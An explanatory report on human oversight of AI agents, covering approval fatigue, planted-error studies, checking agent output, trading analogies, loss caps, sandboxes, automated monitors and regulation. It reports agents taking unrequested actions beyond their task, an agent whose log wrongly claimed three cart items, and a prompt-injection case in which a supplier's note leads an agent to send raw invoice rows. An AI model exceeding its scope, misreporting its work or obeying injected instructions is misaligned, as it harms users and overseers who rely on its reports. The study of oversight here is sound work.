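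Skipping approval can still cause problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 105 of its 290 reports to failures of user review. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports involving both. Because the collection contains only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

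### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Researchers can test whether people read approval prompts by planting a request that is deliberately wrong but harmless to approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

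Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' success rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline looks like fatigue, but it explains few of the failures. In total, 143 testers caught the command and 910 missed it. If testers had kept catching it at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have caught it, or 36 more. Most of those who missed the command would probably have missed it early in the session too. They may have learned to click through prompts in earlier work, failed to understand the command, or seen no reason to care.

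The people in the test had little reason to care, because they were not working on their own code and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A programmer protecting a company's database might well do better. On the other hand, people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them.

The decline is also less certain than it looks, because Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

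Anthropic also does not report how often the testers rejected ordinary prompts. If they rejected 13% of those, the 13.6% rejection rate for the dangerous command would mean they had hardly noticed the difference, but if they rejected 1%, some of them were clearly reading. The 5% rate late in a session is discouragingly close to the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code's users reject, although the two figures come from different people.

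Harmful actions also get through in real use. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026, and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. A model graded the harm. The flagged sessions were not typical, so this is not the rate in everyday work.

### Requests that go beyond the task

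People did much better in Yan's experiment, where the actions were easier to understand. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions during a day of email, travel and errands. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a US$25 airport lounge pass.

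One group of 34 people had to approve or reject every action. They approved 40% of the requests that went beyond the task (96 of 238) and about 94% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, enough to read a short description.

Some approvals of unrequested actions were deliberate. When the assistant offered to call the airport and confirm the flight, which was not part of the task, 88% of people approved, presumably because it seemed helpful. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Approval rates for the other five unrequested actions ranged from 32% to 35%.

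These results show how little an overall approval rate reveals. If d is the share of requests that go beyond the task, this group's approval rate would be:

approval rate = 0.94 × (1 − d) + 0.40 × d

In the experiment, 7 of every 18 requests went beyond the task. The group rejected 60% of those and approved about 73% of all requests. If only 1 request in 100 had gone beyond the task, the same people, judging just as well, would have approved about 93%, the rate Anthropic first reported for Claude Code. Someone who rejected 7% of requests at random, without reading them, would have the same approval rate.

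The calculation assumes that people stay equally careful when bad requests become rare. They probably don't, given what happened to the students whose phone warnings never changed, but the approval rate alone can't show whether they do.

Two other groups in the experiment saw fewer prompts, and neither became more careful. In one, software had already approved eight of the 18 actions, and seven of the ten remaining requests went beyond the task and should have been refused. People approved 46% of those out-of-scope requests.

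In the other group, people first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing whether the assistant could always act, had to ask, or could never act. They mostly chose "ask" and then saw about 11 prompts each. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Part of that difference arose because people could forbid actions in advance, which removed some likely rejections from the count. But when Yan counted every unrequested action, including those the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% still went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything by hand. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

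The comparison is limited because Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, and the analysis of approval rates was exploratory. A session of 18 prompts is also too short to show much about fatigue. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that people will read each prompt properly just because there are fewer of them.

### Checking work that looks finished

In other experiments, people checked what an agent had produced, which is a different task from approving an action in advance. These experiments are useful because the errors were plausible and nothing on the screen flagged them.

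Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had explained in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

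People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

The programmers improved with repetition, fixing 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Seeing how their first solutions had performed may have helped, and so may getting used to the task. People who approve an agent's actions seldom get such feedback, since the effects of a harmful action may appear only much later.

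A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came immediately after one that had failed its checks, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some had deliberately stopped checking once the system was doing well, and one called this a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others realized only after something went wrong that they had stopped. Fatigue describes the first group poorly, because they had decided that checking was not worth the effort.

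Close attention can also fail if the agent's account of its work is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study in which people used an agent that controls a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart contained only two. In another task, about the price of aquarium passes, ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

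The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve people who tested it found errors faster, but they were not meaningfully more accurate and were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Nurses' primed checks, in which the checker hears what to expect before checking, have a similar problem.

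Supervising an agent's plan may prevent some bad actions from reaching the approver. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites with 48 participants. When people supervised through a plan, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people's ability to stop such actions once they became visible did not improve as much. This fits the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code, although the study does not show that rejecting plans prevented the bad actions.

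### How to tell fatigue from justified trust

Planting errors among the requests is the best way to find out what a high approval rate means, but researchers have to compare people's responses to the errors with their responses to ordinary requests, and vary when the errors appear.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People reject planted errors far more often than ordinary requests, however many prompts they have seen | They read the prompts, and most requests deserve approval |
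| They catch planted errors at first but miss them after many prompts | Fatigue |
| They miss planted errors from the start | They don't understand the prompt, or never read it |
| They start catching planted errors when the stakes are higher | They could read the prompts but had chosen not to |

To measure fatigue, researchers would have to randomize how many ordinary prompts each person sees before the planted one. Otherwise they couldn't separate the effect of repetition from differences between fast and slow workers. Asking people afterwards what they approved would also help distinguish informed approvals from uninformed ones, as it did in the experiment with the fake Microsoft prompt.

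Planted errors should also be rare and come without a hint. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a study in which five of 20 requests were for unnecessary data, and every question carried a warning to be careful. Such a study can show whether people recognize a bad request when they are looking for one, but not whether they would notice one among hundreds.

A company could run a version of this test on its own staff. Suppose 50 programmers each answer 100 prompts a day, and each sees one planted error a month, or about one in 2,000 prompts. If the programmers catch 14% of the errors, the company would expect seven catches a month, but chance could easily produce anything from two to 12. After a year it would have 600 results and could estimate the catch rate to within about three percentage points. Programmers might also become more careful after catching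 an error, which would make the test useful as training but less accurate as a measure of their usual attention.

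## Which lessons from trading apply to approving AI agents

Traders and people who approve an AI agent's actions both get many requests for confirmation, and few of the actions would do harm. Both want the work to go ahead, since the trader has a client waiting and the agent stops until somebody answers. They differ mainly in what they know about the action on the screen.

### What each person knows

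| | Trader who sees a soft-limit warning | Person who sees a permission prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who composed the action | The trader | The agent |
| What the person has in mind | A particular order | A goal, and perhaps a plan |
| What triggers the request | An unusual size or price | Usually the type of action |
| What a serious error looks like | Often far too large | Often ordinary |
| What a delay costs | The price can move against the client | Mostly the person's time |

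Retyping is one of the better remedies for a trader's slip, but making a programmer retype an agent's proposed command, such as "python3 setup.py", would do little. A trader who has made a slip can compare the warning with the intended order, but a programmer who asks an agent to repair an installation has no particular command in mind to compare with the proposal.

The programmer is more like the people who approved the Revlon payment, who knew what they wanted to achieve but not what the software would do. A second approver has one advantage over a trader because they haven't just made the error themselves. But the programmer isn't a neutral checker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe.

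Size is also less useful for finding an agent's errors. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

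Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. They split 80 volunteers evenly among four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
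| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version told people, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Its advantage over the log could be chance, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. The benefit of showing the instructions and the history is clearer, though people took about twice as long to decide. Since half of the requests were bad, the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a programmer who might see one bad request in thousands.

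The trading advice to show an order's consequence, not just the numbers typed, seems to apply to agents too, but it is harder to carry out. Software can calculate the value of a basket of shares by multiplying and adding. To describe the effect of an agent sending a file such as report.csv, it has to trace where the file's contents came from.

Some agent actions, such as payments, mass deletions and emails to thousands of people, have a size. If an agent trades shares, limits on quantity and value apply to its orders as they do to a human trader's.

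### Testing the inference

The arithmetic of false alarms applies most directly, because it depends only on how rare errors are and how often correct actions trigger the same request. Many permission prompts are less informative than a soft limit. If an agent asks before every shell command, harmless and harmful commands trigger the prompt equally often, so the prompt is no evidence of an error. By Mizuho's account, the J-Com price warning had the same defect.

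The lesson about habituation also applies to approving AI agents. Experiments with web and phone users support this more strongly than the trading cases do, because regulators never established that habituation caused Citigroup's override. The experiments also resemble permission prompts more closely than they resemble trading. In the three-week phone study, for example, people were judging requests for permission.

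*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about agents. It studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

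Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, partly because the reviewers wrote fewer comments. That argument is weak, since better code would also need fewer comments. Their better evidence is that approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date. If updates to the agents had caused the rise, approval should have risen for new and experienced reviewers alike. But experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would have improved the code they saw, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly.

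Reviewing code is also different from approving actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A reviewer can check code later, but a command may delete a file or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

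Developers in the survey who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who knew of none. Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Still, the result is little evidence that telling people about the danger will make them read the prompts.

The lessons about how firms manage limits are mostly analogies so far. A programmer who permanently allows every Python command is doing something similar to what the Citigroup desk did when it raised its price-move limit and left it there. But a programmer working on a personal project bears most of the loss from a mistake, unlike the desk. The analogy is closer for a company whose employees set the permissions of agents that can reach its customer data.

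Programmers who leave commands to an agent may also gradually lose the ability to judge them, a problem the trading cases do not show because traders keep practising as they enter orders. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. They base their position on research into many kinds of automation and do not measure how quickly people who approve commands lose the skill.

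### What a cap does that a reviewer cannot

If approvers miss most errors, a firm can reduce the damage an error does. The expected loss is:

expected loss = N × p × (1 − c) × L

Here N is the number of actions, p the share that are wrong, c the share of errors the reviewer catches, and L the loss from each error that gets through. In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, one in 1,000 is wrong, and each error that gets through costs US$1 million. If the reviewer catches 10% of errors, a little less than the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, 0.9 errors get through on average.

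| Arrangement | Errors that get through | Loss per error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer catches 10% | 0.9 | US$1 million | US$900,000 |
| The reviewer catches 90% | 0.1 | US$1 million | US$100,000 |
| The reviewer catches 10%, and a cap limits each loss | 0.9 | US$5,000 | US$4,500 |
| The cap works without a reviewer | 1 | US$5,000 | US$5,000 |

Without the cap, a reviewer could miss no more than one error in 222 to bring the expected loss down to US$4,500. With the cap, the reviewer saves US$500. At ten seconds per action, reviewing every action takes about 2.8 hours, so the review saves money only if the reviewer's time costs less than about US$180 an hour.

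The example makes the cap look more effective than it is, because it assumes that every loss is a sum of money. A US$5,000 cap cannot limit the harm from a leaked customer list. A cap on each action can also fail in the same way as a size limit that checks only child orders. An agent that repeats a wrong payment of US$5,000 two hundred times loses US$1 million, so the software has to limit the total as well.

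### Other ways to avoid asking each time

A sandbox, which confines the agent to a restricted area, removes most of the prompts and protects even people who never read them. But useful work often requires access to something outside the sandbox, and every exception allows some errors to have effects there. In the invoice example, the agent needed both the invoices and a way to email the auditor, so a sandbox that allowed both would still have let it send the raw rows. An agent can also do harm inside the sandbox, such as by deleting the only copy of a project.

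Scope limits restrict which kinds of action an agent may take. They work only if somebody sets them firmly, and the participants who wrote their own rules in Yan's experiment rarely did. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for 16. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. The categories were broad, which probably made "never" unattractive. Someone who wants the assistant to book a taxi can't forbid all spending, but could forbid spending more than US$50.

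Software also has to recognize which actions a rule covers. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools into categories from their descriptions. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a category, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. It also labeled five of ten deliberately difficult tools inconsistently. Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive the model, which would presumably produce more errors.

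Making an agent's actions reversible helps people who can't judge a command but can recognize a bad result. A system can save a copy of each file before the agent changes it, or hold an outgoing email for ten minutes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy were limits on an agent's actions, visibility into them or a way to undo them. But someone still has to notice the mistake in time. Citigroup's trader took more than ten minutes to notice a sale thousands of times too large, and an email can't be recalled after it is delivered.

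In automated review, each action is approved by software, which doesn't get tired, instead of a person. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traced where each file came from and compared the agent's next action with the user's instructions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, one agent did something forbidden in 5.0% of test cases, down from 43.3%.

The monitor recorded the agent's actions and ignored its reports, which makes it more independent than a nurse who has already heard the dose. A reviewing model that resembles the agent may be less independent because it could misunderstand a command in the same way. Automated review also takes control away from users. Michael and Roesner criticize commercial agents for offering it as the only alternative to constant approval requests, sometimes without letting users control it.

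The remaining option is to reserve prompts for a few serious actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model in which a reviewer who tires can let more harm through when the agent asks for approval of every action. The result comes from a simulation using real scored actions rather than from observing people.

In the invented example, suppose that 20 of the 1,000 actions account for 80% of the expected errors, and the agent asks only about those 20. If the reviewer catches half of the errors among them, 0.6 errors get through, compared with 0.9 when the agent asks about everything. If the reviewer still catches only 10%, 0.92 get through. Asking selectively lets fewer errors through only if the reviewer catches more than 12.5% of the errors in the selected group. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts did not become more careful, so a firm can't assume that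 its reviewers will improve even that much.

Fewer prompts would still save a lot of time and make it practical to include in each one the history and instructions that helped Hossain's volunteers. At 33 seconds each, 20 such prompts take 11 minutes, and 1,000 take more than nine hours.

### What the rules ask of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on its output. The text calls this tendency automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

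The obligations for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so Article 14 would not normally apply to a programming agent.

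Awareness is a low standard, because a provider could arguably meet it with a notice about automation bias that people would soon stop reading. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for focusing on providers, because this does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The company using a system decides how many requests each person answers and how quickly. Article 14 lets a provider specify measures for that company to take, but a provider cannot know that a desk will be short of staff on a particular day, as Citigroup's was.

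For identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the article generally requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately. Requiring separate checks is important, since nurses' double checks were seldom independent. Police and border authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

Financial regulators have so far published mostly questions and expectations about agents. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, published *Emerging Trend in GenAI* on 27 January 2026, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). The post lists agents acting without human approval as a risk and notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. Traders often rely on such knowledge when they correctly override a size warning.

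The *GenAI* section of FINRA's annual report suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. Some firms are already looking at agents that devise trading strategies and execute orders with varying human oversight, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. The SEC's rule on order limits should still protect the market when agents trade, because brokers must reject excessive orders whether a person or an agent composed them.

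*The Mills Review*, published by the UK's FCA in July 2026, predicts that retail finance will move from occasional decisions by people to continuous services that customers delegate to AI. About 20% of UK consumers, or 11 million adults, are likely to use such agents, according to *FCA’s Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm Freeths. The review describes five levels of autonomy. At the third, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, the AI might draw up a plan for switching providers while the customer supplies preferences.

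A customer who must approve every step has not really delegated the task, so these services will depend heavily on limits that customers set in advance. Yan's participants mostly avoided setting firm limits, which suggests that providers will need sensible defaults.

Another law firm's summary, TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, adds that firms using AI against fraud should retain "meaningful human control" where a decision could harm customers. It is hard to know when human control is meaningful.

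### Can a human overseer make a bad system look safe?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws and guidelines, and found that none of those calling for meaningful oversight defined it. The policies assume that people can correct an algorithm's errors, but Green argues that most research contradicts this. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check, which is a problem for a law that relies on people being aware of the bias.

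Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. Officials who doubt an algorithm allow it on condition that a person reviews its decisions. If the person can't correct it, the condition settles the officials' doubts without preventing the harm. The reviewer can also be blamed for the algorithm's mistakes. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

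The argument concerns government decisions about people, but it extends fairly easily to agents. A company can cite permission prompts to justify giving an agent wide access, and after an accident it can point out that the user clicked "approve". Citigroup's statement that its 2022 loss arose from "an individual error" similarly shifted attention away from the bank's controls.

The strongest reply is that oversight doesn't have to catch every error to be worth having. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as one layer in a larger system of risk management and notes that oversight cannot address all risks. In the uncapped example, even a reviewer who misses 90% of errors reduces the expected loss by US$100,000. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the concern that oversight merely legitimizes imperfect systems, but examines when oversight works.

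The evidence does not rule out such conditions. Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that people do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. Much of his evidence concerns people correcting algorithms that predict better than they do. The user of an agent has a different task, because the user is the authority on what they asked for. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action by hand rejected most of the unrequested ones.

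This reply works only if having a reviewer does not weaken the other layers. Suppose the company with the US$5,000 cap feels safer because a person approves each action, and raises the cap to US$10,000. If the reviewer catches 10% of errors, the expected loss is US$9,000, compared with US$5,000 under the old cap with no reviewer. Raising the cap by more than about 11% cancels the reviewer's benefit.

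Green wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. He does not propose removing the human overseers. A company could apply the requirement for evidence to an AI agent by planting errors among the permission prompts, to see whether reviewers catch them, before it gives the agent wider access.
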